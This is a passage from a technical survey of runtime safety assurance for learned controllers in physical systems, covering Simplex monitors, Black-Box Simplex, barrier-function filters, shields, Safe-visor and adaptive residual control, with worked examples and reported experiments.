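Hobbs and colleagues also simulate a car that starts from rest at −1.75 with a controller that always commands full acceleration. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the switching rule lets the car accelerate for 1.3 seconds and then brakes it for 1.1 seconds. After two more bursts of acceleration, each followed by braking, the car reaches the wall at zero speed, three seconds after it started. From then on, the command alternates between 0.2 seconds of full acceleration and 0.2 seconds of full reverse, and the car moves back and forth over a distance of 0.01.

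Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. The car remains safe, but chattering wears out actuators, can interrupt onboard equipment and makes the ride unpleasant. It happens here because the monitor is unlatched, meaning it returns control as soon as the learner's command passes the check. A latched monitor leaves the backup controller in charge until a further condition holds, such as the car backing away a certain distance or a human operator approving the return.

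A milder remedy, hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for taking control and giving it back. In the spring example, the backup controller could take over when *h* falls to 0.1 and give control back when *h* rises to 0.3. Both remedies reduce the learner's time in control, but neither weakens the safety proof, because the backup controller can safely keep control for as long as necessary.

Switching can also change a command more than safety requires. At position −8 and a speed of 3.9, an acceleration of 0.01 would still have been safe, and a filter that makes the smallest safe change would have applied about that much instead of full braking.

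### Unnecessary interventions

A Simplex monitor checks whether the backup controller could rescue the plant, which is stricter than checking whether the learner is about to cause harm. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the learner could safely move the plant back and forth between states A and B forever. But the backup controller would fail if it took over at B, so the monitor never lets the learner leave A. Similarly, if a car's backup controller can only brake, the monitor will stop a learner that was about to steer around a wall.

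Verification software adds to the problem because, to be safe, it rounds outwards when it calculates the states the plant could reach. These small overestimates accumulate, so the set it proves safe can be much smaller than the true one. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the proven set while the system is running. When the learner's command would take the plant outside this set, their software tries to prove that the backup controller could recover from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds that state and the states that follow from it to the set, and later allows them without a new proof.

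They demonstrated this on a simulation of two connected water tanks. Neither tank may fill above 0.8 metres, and if the level in the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 metres, it has to reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The second requirement goes beyond ordinary safety because something must happen by a deadline. They ran the system for 500 control cycles with each of three stand-ins for a learner, which supplied no water, a constant flow or a random flow. The safe set grew differently in each case, depending on which states the controller tried to visit. New proofs should become rarer over time if the learner is frozen, but a learner that keeps changing might keep needing them.

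Miller and colleagues went further and trained a neural network to do the switching. In one version, it earns a reward of 1 for each step in which the untrusted controller is in charge, and a penalty for entering a forbidden state. They prove that the best policy is safe, if a safe one exists, when the penalty is

*r* / (γ*ⁿ*(1 − γ)),

where *r* is the largest reward per step, γ is the factor by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay, and *n* is the number of states. In the experiments they replaced *n* with the maximum number of steps in a run. With their γ of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, the penalty comes to about 1,500.

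The trained network caused no violations in tests, and it often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than the look-ahead monitors did. However, the proof applies only to the policy that earns the most reward, which training may not find. The monitor is also a learned component in this design, so the trusted core has the verification problem that Simplex was supposed to avoid.

### Black-Box Simplex

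Another approach keeps the monitor free of learning but drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the backup controller with an unverified planner. At each step, the planner produces a sequence of commands that begins with the learner's latest proposal. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if the plant would stay safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever. It then stores the sequence and sends the first command, which is the learner's, to the plant. If the sequence fails the check, the monitor discards it and sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

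For the car at −8, the planner might propose one step of full acceleration, then 40 steps of full braking, then no acceleration. The simulated car hits the wall, so the monitor returns to the previous plan, whose next command is to brake. If a bug makes the planner propose one step of coasting followed by braking at half strength, the monitor discards that plan too, although coasting was safe, so a faulty planner makes the system more cautious but not less safe.

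The proof is again by induction, but it follows the stored plan instead of the safe set. If a plan is safe forever, the rest of it after the first command is too, and the monitor replaces it only with another plan that is safe forever. The system therefore needs a safe initial plan and a correct model. It stays safe even if the planner fails or the check finishes late, because the stored plan can always supply the next command.

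A monitor that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem: the learner's commands all reach the plant if each command leaves some safe way to continue, the planner always finds one, and the monitor always recognises it as safe.

Miller and colleagues classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the backup controller can recover from every permitted state. The proof does not need that condition, but it requires the monitor to establish that the system will stay safe indefinitely, not just until the simulation ends. In their case studies, Mehmood and colleagues show this geometrically, since vehicles moving apart in straight lines will not collide later.

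One case study simulates robots that start around a circle of radius 10 and cross to the opposite side. The main controller and the planner both use model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future commands. Mehmood and colleagues made both unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. With seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve, the monitor rejected the main controller's command ten times, but every robot still reached its target. No two robots came closer than 1.724, and the required minimum was 1.7. For seven robots, a check that allowed for disturbances took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

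In the other case study, the neural networks are in the backup planner, and the main controller flies each aircraft straight across a circle. The networks are compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers have mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues applied it to groups of simulated F-16s, all flying towards the centre of the circle at 807 feet per second. They set the required separation at 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

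| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced much larger detours. The results support the claim that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system. But the monitor's model matched the simulated aircraft, and a margin of half a foot would offer little protection in real flight.

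The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so for fifteen aircraft on a single processor it would run less than four times faster. In the two seconds between decisions, the monitor could then simulate about seven seconds of flight, but the aircraft take almost a minute to reach the middle of the larger circles. A real system would probably need faster code or more processors.

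### Several backup controllers

Some plants need more than one backup manoeuvre. An aircraft may have to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, and a manoeuvre that avoids one danger can lead into another. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. An integrated system searches for a manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers at once, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, even if the aircraft then enters forbidden airspace.

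Jäger and colleagues also use several backup controllers, but to give the learner more freedom. For their delivery robot, with its one-metre limit, they tested 24 settings of a standard path-following controller and chose two as backups, one driving at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower backup can recover from more states, but the faster one gets the robot back to the path sooner.

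Most of the verification happens before the robot drives. Software divides the possible errors in position and heading into cells, and the possible curvatures of the path into narrow bands. A cell is safe for a given band if every trajectory from it stays within a metre of the path and reaches a small central region, where the backup controller is stable at any curvature. Verifying one controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead and builds a safe region from the cells that are safe for all the relevant bands. This region is usually larger than one that must be safe at every possible curvature.

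The learner stays in control as long as at least one backup controller could recover from the predicted state. If none could, the monitor switches to the last backup that qualified. During the recovery, the monitor may change to a faster backup but never to a slower one, so it cannot switch rapidly back and forth between them. The learner regains control once the robot is well inside the central region.

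The first tests were simulations that used the same equations as the proof. Jäger and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in every run. The robot never strayed more than a metre from the path. Having both backups gave the main controller slightly more freedom. The monitor took over at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 for the slower backup alone and 0.39 for the faster one.

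Results were much worse on real hardware. When the monitor predicted only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11.4 metres from its path. Jäger and colleagues then made the monitor predict further ahead, so that the backup controller took over earlier. At ten periods, each backup on its own kept the robot within a metre of its path. With both backups, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller. Three failures are too few to show that two backups are worse than one. At fifteen periods, the robot strayed no more than 0.69 metres with any set-up. Jäger and colleagues found this extra margin by experiment, and their proof does not cover it.

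They then tested a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver. It made three runs on an urban test track, with a prediction horizon of twelve control periods. The monitor intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within about 0.41 metres of the path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track. In the earlier tests on the physical robot, the monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period.

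### Sharing perception with the trusted core

A monitor can also intervene too often because it has too little information about its surroundings. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in self-driving cars. They build on Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a simple, verified program finds obstacles with a laser scanner and stops the car if the learned system has missed one. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

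In Synergistic Simplex, the learned system and the trusted core send information to each other. When the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the trusted core sends back the constraint that the action broke, such as the location of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car brakes only if the new plan also fails. The safety guarantee still holds because the trusted core checks every action. An earlier design, Neural Simplex, also sends information back to the learned system and uses it for retraining.

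Passing information from the learned system to the trusted core is riskier, because a learned component can then give the check wrong information. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the learned output and the learned obstacle detector do not feed into each other. This excludes, for example, a learned preprocessing step that supplies the detector, because one fault there could make both the detector and the check miss the same obstacle. Lane detection meets the condition, and the trusted core uses it to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignore the rest.

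In Synergistic Simplex, as in Perception Simplex, a missed obstacle provably cannot cause unsafe behaviour if the lane information is correct. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, Synergistic Simplex gives less protection than Perception Simplex. Suppose that a lane fault leads directly to unsafe behaviour with probability 0.2, that a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5 if nothing catches it, and that a lane fault misleads the trusted core with probability 0.5. Under the paper's formulas, the probability of unsafe behaviour is then 0.6 with no protection, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex.

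Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car with wrong lane information is dangerous anyway, like a car with faulty brakes. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because engineers can test brakes much more thoroughly than a learned lane detector. Two outputs can also fail together even if neither feeds into the other. In the car they tested, a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could affect both.

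The experiments used a driving simulator in which the learned system was made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped the car every time. When it was in the next lane, no car crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only one of ten routes, compared with seven for the version that used lane information. The driving network could not accept constraints from the trusted core, so a separate test of sending those constraints used a different planner, which completed 29 of 39 runs. All the experiments assumed correct lane detection, so they measured the benefit of sharing lane information but not the added risk when it is wrong.

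## Checking and correcting each command

A switching monitor sends the plant either the learner's command or the backup controller's, whereas a safety filter changes an unsafe command only as much as needed to make it safe. For plants whose state varies continuously, engineers often build these filters from a control barrier function, which limits how fast the plant can approach the edge of its safe set.

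### Slowing down before the edge

The car approaching the wall, at position *x*₁ and speed *x*₂, can stop in time as long as *h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂² is zero or more. If its acceleration is *u*, the chain rule gives

*h*′ = −2*x*₂(1 + *u*).

The car stays safe if *h* never falls once it reaches zero. But a filter cannot wait until then to act, because the edge of the safe set has no width, and the car could be short of it at one check and past it at the next. Hobbs and colleagues therefore use a condition that applies throughout the safe set:

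*h*′ ≥ −α(*h*).

The designer chooses the strengthening term α, which must be zero when *h* is zero and increase with *h*. This lets *h* fall quickly far from the edge, but only slowly near it and not at all at the edge. If α(*h*) = *h*, then *h* can decay no faster than exponentially, so it never reaches zero from a positive value.

While the car is moving forward, this choice of α limits its acceleration to

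*u* ≤ *h*/(2*x*₂) − 1.

The table shows what happens at position −8 if the learner proposes full acceleration. The last column uses a steeper strengthening term.

| Speed | *h* | Switching monitor | Highest acceleration if α(*h*) = *h* | Highest acceleration if α(*h*) = 10*h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | accepts full acceleration | 0.17 | 1 (no correction) |
| 3.9 | 0.79 | brakes fully | −0.90 | 0.01 |

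With α(*h*) = *h*, the filter intervenes at a speed of 3, when the car is still far from danger. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, it behaves much more like the switching monitor, except that at a speed of 3.9 it makes only the smallest correction that keeps the car safe for the next 0.1 seconds. A much steeper α would be unsafe with checks every 0.1 seconds, because *h* could fall below zero between them.

Intervening early makes the ride smoother. Suppose the car starts from rest at −1.75 and the learner always commands full acceleration. The switching monitor let the car accelerate for 1.3 seconds and then braked fully. A continuously updated filter with α(*h*) = *h* starts to reduce the acceleration after 0.66 seconds. The car's speed peaks at about 0.83 instead of 1.3, its braking never exceeds 0.45, and it does not chatter at the wall.

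The filter slows the car and limits what a learner can try. After three seconds, the switched car has reached the wall, but the filtered car is still about 0.15 short of it. A learner trying to find out how late it can brake could never test the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe choosing α as a trade-off between a gradual response deep inside the safe set and an abrupt one near its edge.

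### Finding the nearest allowed command

The same method works for any plant whose equations have the form *x*′ = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* may contain several commands, such as steering and acceleration. In a given state, *h*′ then depends linearly on *u*, and the barrier condition becomes

*a*·*u* + *b* ≥ 0, where *a* = ∇*h*·*g* and *b* = ∇*h*·*f* + α(*h*).

For the car, *a* is −2*x*₂ and *b* is −2*x*₂ + α(*h*). At each check the filter solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear constraints:

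minimise ‖*u* − *u*des‖² subject to *a*·*u* + *b* ≥ 0 and the actuator limits.

Here *u*des is the learner's command. If it violates a single barrier condition and the actuator limits do not matter, the solution is

*u* = *u*des − ((*a*·*u*des + *b*)/‖*a*‖²)*a*.

This changes the command only in the direction that affects *h*. For example, a car about to hit something ahead would keep its steering command if steering had no immediate effect on *h*. Each additional barrier function adds one linear constraint to the program.

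For the guarantee to hold, every state in the safe set must have an available command that satisfies the condition. The car meets this requirement because full braking always makes *h*′ zero. The command must also directly affect *h*′. The distance to the wall, −*x*₁, therefore doesn't work as *h*, because it changes at the rate −*x*₂, which the current acceleration does not affect. A filter could not enforce the resulting condition even with unlimited brakes. Including the speed in *h* solves the problem here, and "high-order" barrier functions extend the method to other cases.

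For a complex plant, finding *h* is as hard as finding the safe set of a switching monitor. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative filter that, like a simulation-based monitor, simulates a backup manoeuvre. It calculates how a small change in the current command would shift each point of the simulated trajectory, then limits the command so that the shifted trajectory would still pass the monitor's test. This filter needs more computation, and its backup controller's commands must vary smoothly with the state.

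### Shields for discrete states

A shield is a filter for systems that have a finite number of states or can be described that way. Software computes the shield from a logical specification. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018).

The specification usually uses linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "always not collide" is a complete specification. The software turns it into a shield by working backwards from the states that violate it.

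For example, in a version where the car moves in whole cells, the driver raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged at each step. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed, and crashes if there are fewer free cells than that before the wall. With no free cells and a speed of 2, every command causes a crash, so the software removes that state. With two free cells and a speed of 3, braking leads to the state just removed and the other commands cause a crash, so the software removes this state too. It repeats this process until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are those with at least *s*(*s* − 1)/2 free cells at speed *s*.

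The shield allows only commands that lead to a remaining state. With six free cells and a speed of 3, the learner may coast or brake but not accelerate. If the environment can also change, for example because a pedestrian might step out, a state remains only if at least one command is safe whatever the environment does. Adding a counter to the state lets the shield also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as a ban on accelerating three times in a row.

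Checking every action can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 networks on each of two navigation tasks. On the simpler task, the five best had no collisions in 100 random trials, but formal verification found inputs that would make each of them collide. In longer tests without a shield, their collision rates ranged from 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. A shield prevented every collision and changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but it made the computation 31 to 40 times slower.

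The solution is to run the shield only where the network could not be verified. One program divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A second program tries to prove that the network behaves correctly in each of those regions. Any region where the proof fails goes on the unsafe list. This list held about 60,000 regions on average, so a third program merges neighbouring regions to make it quicker to search. Merging can add safe inputs to the list, which takes extra time but does not weaken the guarantee.

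On the simpler task, the shield was then active 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the slowdown fell to a factor of between 13 and 22. On the other task, in which a robot crossed an unknown arena, the slowdown fell from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.5 and 3.6. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof on that task to save time, so its guarantee is only probabilistic.

This method suits a frozen network better than one that keeps learning. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on the simpler task. After every update, engineers would have to repeat them or go back to running the shield all the time.

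### Safe-visor and tolerated risk

In a random environment, it is often impossible to guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, arbitrarily strong gusts are possible, so every command carries some risk. With Safe-visor, the architecture that Zhong and colleagues based on software sandboxes, the designer instead chooses a tolerated probability of violation, ρ, for a whole run of *H* steps.

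The fallback controller, called the safety advisor, comes from a calculation done in advance. Software divides the safe states into small cells and the commands into a short list. For each cell *x* and command *u*, it calculates the probability *T*(*y* | *x*, *u*) that the next state will be in cell *y*, with one extra cell representing all the unsafe states. It then works backwards from the end of the run:

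*V*ₙ₊₁(*x*) = the minimum over *u* of Σ *T*(*y* | *x*, *u*)*V*ₙ(*y*), summed over all cells *y*.

*V*ₙ(*x*) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation within *n* steps. It is always 1 in the unsafe cell, and *V*₀ is 0 in all the others. The advisor issues the command that achieves the minimum.

The supervisor decides whether to accept the learner's command. After *k* steps, it calculates the risk *r* of accepting the command now and letting the advisor control the plant for the rest of the run:

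*r* = Σ *T*(*y* | *x*, *u*)*V*(*y*), using *V* for the *H* − *k* − 1 steps that would remain.

It also keeps a record of the risks already taken. If *p*ₜ was the probability that step *t* would cause a violation, the supervisor accepts the new command only if

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)(1 − *r*) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Suppose ρ is 1 per cent and the product for the earlier steps is 0.996. The supervisor accepts a command with a risk of 0.5 per cent, because 0.996 × 0.995 is about 0.991. It rejects one with a risk of 0.7 per cent, because the product would be about 0.989. Because the limit covers the whole run, the record includes risks that caused no harm. A learner that took a separate 0.5 per cent risk at each of 40 steps would have an 18 per cent chance of a violation, although each risk alone was below the limit.

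Zhong and colleagues simulated a heated room that had to stay between 19 and 21°C for six hours, with one command every nine minutes. It was −1°C outside, the room started at 19.01°C, and random noise affected its temperature. They set ρ to 1 per cent and used a deliberately bad controller that never turned on the heater. They simulated a million runs.

| Controller | Runs that stayed within the limits |
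|---|---|
| Bad controller alone | 0% |
| Safety advisor alone | 99.18% |
| Bad controller with Safe-visor | 99.02% |

The supervisor accepted 19 per cent of the bad controller's commands, using up nearly all of the tolerated risk. Each decision took about 33 microseconds.

The proof of the 1 per cent limit has a gap, however, because it assumes that every command sent to the plant passes the supervisor's test. After an unlucky step, even the advisor's command may fail it. Suppose the first command leads with equal probability to a good state, where the advisor can avoid all risk, or to a bad one, where even the advisor's commands lead to a violation 2 per cent of the time. The average risk is 1 per cent, so the supervisor accepts the command. In the good state, it then accepts a second command with a 1 per cent risk, because the first step carried no immediate danger. The total probability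 of a violation is half of 1 per cent plus half of 2 per cent, or 1.5 per cent. The limit holds if the advisor's commands would always pass the test, so a designer should check this as well.

The first version also did not account for the error introduced by dividing the states into cells. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a supervisor that first checks that the simplified model will stay close enough to the real plant if the learner's command is applied. If so, it calculates the risk, with an allowance for the remaining error. The risk test has the same form as before, so the gap in the proof probably remains.

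This version also allows rules that depend on what has already happened. In one simulation, an electric motor's speed had to stay within a wide band, and once it had entered a narrow central band, a stricter limit applied from then on. The learner was a network trained to follow a target speed. Without Safe-visor, every run broke the rules. With Safe-visor and a tolerated probability of 0.1 per cent of breaking them, all 100,000 seven-minute runs obeyed the rules, and the supervisor accepted about 85 per cent of the network's commands.

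The calculation becomes impractical for plants with many state variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially. For a model of two cars with three state variables, the full table of probabilities would have taken up about 149,000 gigabytes. Zhong and colleagues shrank the table to about 1.6 megabytes by reducing the model to one variable, and they accounted for the lost accuracy in the risk calculation.

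The results on real hardware are less encouraging. Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, had a quadrotor follow a ground vehicle, staying within half a metre of it along each horizontal axis. The risk calculation treated the vehicle as an opponent and assumed its worst possible movements. In simulation, the supervisor accepted about 70 per cent of a random controller's commands, and every run was safe. On the physical quadrotor, it accepted only 2.5 per cent of a trained network's commands along one axis and 8 per cent along the other. The quadrotor stayed within its limits, but the advisor supplied nearly all the commands. Zhong and colleagues say the network performed worse in flight because the model used to train it did not match the real quadrotor.

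### Missing rules and impossible demands

A filter enforces only the property it was given. The wall filter would let the learner hit a cyclist, because nothing in *h* represents cyclists. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having requirements that can be written in logical form and access to a model of the environment. Researchers have responded with ways to express more kinds of rules, including the motor's history-dependent limits and, in some shields, rules about numerical quantities. This helps engineers include rules they knew about but couldn't state before, but a filter still won't enforce a rule that nobody thought to include.

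Adding rules makes it more likely that no command satisfies them all. Suppose a truck is following the car closely, so a second rule forbids braking harder than 0.5. At position −8 and a speed of 3.9, the wall filter with α(*h*) = *h* requires braking of at least 0.90. The car can meet either rule alone, but not both. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for a filter with several barrier functions to have a solution. A designer can use them to find conflicts before the car drives.

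Disturbances can cause the same problem even when there is only one rule. If wind can push the car towards the wall with an acceleration of up to 0.1, full braking no longer stops *h* from falling at the edge of the safe set. A robust barrier function is based on only the braking that remains in the worst case. Here it is *h* = −1.8*x*₁ − *x*₂², which lowers the highest safe speed at position −8 from 4 to about 3.8. The filter then has to satisfy the condition for every possible disturbance. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the set of possible disturbances has flat sides and corners, checking the corners is enough.

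They also recommend having a backup controller ready in case the quadratic program has no solution. The backup gives the plant a command, but that command may not satisfy every rule. In the truck example, the designer would still have to decide in advance which collision is more important to avoid.

### Safe but never arriving

Even a filter that always finds a safe command may stop the plant from reaching its operating point. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly, and its controller always steers it straight towards its operating point at (0, 0). The robot starts at (6, 0), and a round pillar of radius 1 stands at (3, 0). When the robot reaches the pillar's edge at (4, 0), the controller commands a velocity of (−4, 0). The nearest command that does not drive the robot into the pillar is zero velocity, so the robot stops at (4, 0) and never reaches (0, 0).

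A small sideways push would free this robot, since its controller would then steer it around the pillar. But if the controller corrected sideways errors more than four times as strongly as forward ones, the robot would return to the same spot after a small push. Changing α does not remove the resting point, because *h* is zero there and α(0) is always zero. Reis, Aguilar and Tabuada drew attention to such stable resting points in 2020. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also covers filtered systems that cycle forever or move away without limit.

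A cart balancing a pole near the end of its track could fail in the last of these ways. The cart has to move towards the end to stay under the pole, but a filter that protects only the cart's position stops it, and the pole falls. The same problem arises in the system *x*₁′ = *u*, *x*₂′ = *x*₂ − *u*. The controller *u* = *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ brings this system to zero from any state. But if a filter keeps *x*₁ at or below 1 and the system starts at (1, 1), the controller commands 5 and the filter reduces this to 0. *x*₁ then stays at 1, as specified, while *x*₂ grows exponentially. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) studies such cases through minimum phase conditions, which concern the behaviour of the parts of the state that *h* leaves out.

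A designer can now test for these failures in linear plants with the simplest barrier functions. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which the filtered system has unwanted equilibria, diverges, or returns to its operating point exponentially fast from every state.

Another remedy is to add a Lyapunov condition to the quadratic program, so that the chosen command also brings the plant closer to its operating point. This does not rule out unwanted resting points either. *A Unified Stability Analysis* gives conditions for them that apply to both this combined design and the plain filter. The paper also describes an earlier proposal in which neural networks predict how long the plant will stay stuck and adjust α to shorten the delay.

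Filtering does not make a learner converge if its own commands would not. The filter passes every command that satisfies its conditions, so the learner can drive in circles within the safe set forever. A strict Lyapunov condition would prevent that, but it would also forbid any experiment that temporarily moved the plant further from its operating point.

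## Restricting which controllers the learner can become

Monitors and filters check commands while the plant is running. A designer can instead restrict training so that every controller the learner can become keeps the plant stable. No mechanism then has to intervene at run time, and the controllers tried during training are as stable as the final one. Unlike a safety filter, these designs also bring the plant back towards its operating point. Most guarantee stability but not safety, so a plant with forbidden states still needs a separate check.

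A very small plant is enough to compare them. Its state *x* is a single number, such as a machine's distance from its intended position. At each step,

next state = 0.5*x* + correction + disturbance.

The coefficient 0.5 already includes the effect of a base controller, which subtracts 0.7*x*. Without it, the coefficient might be 1.2, and errors would grow by 20 per cent a step. With no disturbance and no correction from the learner, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1.

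### Limiting the size of the correction

Suppose the correction is *kx* and training chooses *k*. The next state is (0.5 + *k*)*x* plus the disturbance, so the plant is stable if *k* is between −1.5 and 0.5. Setting *k* to −0.5 removes an error in one step.

The small-gain rule gives a stable range for *k* without an analysis of the combined system. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. A steady correction of 1 moves the state to 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. No other correction of that size moves the state further, so the plant's gain is 2. The correction's gain is |*k*|, so each pass around the loop multiplies a signal by at most 2|*k*|. If this factor is below 1, the signal shrinks on every pass and the loop is stable, so the rule allows *k* between −0.5 and 0.5.

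That is only half of the true range, because gain measures the size of a correction but not its sign. A correction of −*x* opposes the error and a correction of +*x* adds to it, but both have a gain of 1. The rule excludes even more of the range for plants that recover slowly, which are the ones a learner could improve most. If the coefficient were 0.9, the plant's gain would be 10 and the rule would allow *k* only between −0.1 and 0.1, far from the best value of −0.9.

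In return, the designer needs to know very little about the learner. The correction can come from a neural network that changes at every step. If its output never exceeds 0.4 times the size of *x*, an undisturbed error shrinks by at least 10 per cent a step, whatever else the network does.

Residual reinforcement learning also adds a learned correction to a conventional controller, but usually without such a limit. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), a robot arm has to insert a block between two standing blocks whose orientations vary. A hand-engineered controller moves the arm, and the learned correction handles the blocks' motion, which is hard to model. The arm performs reasonably from the first trial, so the learner needs less data. However, Barbara, Wang and colleagues point out in *React to Surprises* (2025) that designers of residual learners seldom enforce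 stability, and that the small-gain rule would usually be too restrictive.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) describes a residual design, in which a network learns a correction to a certified base controller. The correction starts at zero, so training begins with the base controller unchanged. As training changes the network's weights, a projection step moves them back if necessary to preserve safety. The correction switches off close to the operating point, where the base controller acts alone.

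A cruder method caps the correction at a fixed size. If the correction in the example can never exceed 1, an undisturbed state ends up no further than 2 from zero. But it may stay at 2, because a learner that always applies the full correction in one direction will hold it there. The method also requires that the base controller can recover from any state the capped correction can push the plant into. This is true of the example, but not of a pole that a strong enough push can knock over.

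Two recent designs cap a correction that keeps learning in operation. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) limits the correction's inputs, weights and overall gain, and reduces the gain again when performance is normal. It also suppresses corrections that oppose the base policy. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) regulates how much of the correction reaches the plant with a gate. In both, the base is a frozen learned policy, so the cap can preserve only the stability that policy already has. The first design also transfers persistent corrections into the base policy, after which engineers would have to verify it again.

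### Putting the learner in an outer loop

The learner can also set targets for an inner controller that operates the actuators, rather than operating them itself. AC-RL, a design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines adaptive control (AC) with reinforcement learning (RL) in this way. The thesis *AC-RL* (Guha, 2022) describes an inner loop that moves the plant towards a reference system while an outer loop steers the whole system towards approximately optimal performance.

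The reference system is a simulated, fault-free copy of the plant, and the learned policy controls the copy. If the example plant's actuator wears out and delivers only half of each command, the plant lags behind its copy. The inner loop multiplies the commands by an adjustable factor, which starts at 1 and rises while the plant lags. A factor of 2 would compensate exactly. The simplest rule for adjusting such factors changes each one in proportion to the tracking error times the signal that the factor multiplies. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) adds momentum to this rule, as many methods for training neural networks do.

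The proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error to the squared errors in the adjustable parameters. This function never increases, so both kinds of error stay bounded from any starting state, and the tracking error tends to zero. The parameters may not reach their true values unless the signals vary enough to distinguish them.

The inner loop adjusts itself during operation, while the learned policy stays frozen after training in simulation. AC-RL therefore puts the continuing adaptation in the trusted core, where it follows a fixed rule that engineers have analysed. This works only if faults can weaken the actuators but not reverse them, and if the plant's unknown nonlinear forces act through the same channels as the commands and are a weighted sum of known functions. The learned policy must also keep the reference system's state bounded, so the guarantee is not fully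 independent of the learner. However, engineers can study the reference system in software, where it matches its own equations exactly.

Annaswamy and colleagues tested AC-RL on a simulated quadrotor that had ten seconds to land on a moving platform. The table shows the share of successful landings after one propeller suddenly lost thrust. The meta-learned policy is a comparison method in which a neural network learns how to update the policy.

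| Thrust lost | AC-RL | Learned policy alone | Meta-learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 10% | 88% | 74% | 78% |
| 25% | 73% | 34% | 41% |
| 50% | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| 75% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

When the quadrotor's mass, length and inertia varied by up to 25 per cent instead, the meta-learned policy did best, with 88 per cent against 82 for AC-RL and 48 for the learned policy alone. It had trained on these same variations, but not on a damaged propeller. The comparison supports using AC-RL for faults absent from training.

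With 50 per cent of the thrust gone, AC-RL still failed to land the quadrotor in nearly half of the trials. The tracking error vanishes eventually, but not necessarily before the landing deadline. Motors also have limited strength, so for a plant that is not stable by itself, Annaswamy and colleagues can guarantee bounded behaviour only from a limited set of starting states. Another weakness they note is that the inner loop makes a damaged plant behave like a healthy one. A quadrotor with a broken propeller might do better with a gentler approach to the platform.

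### Learning the settings of a simple controller

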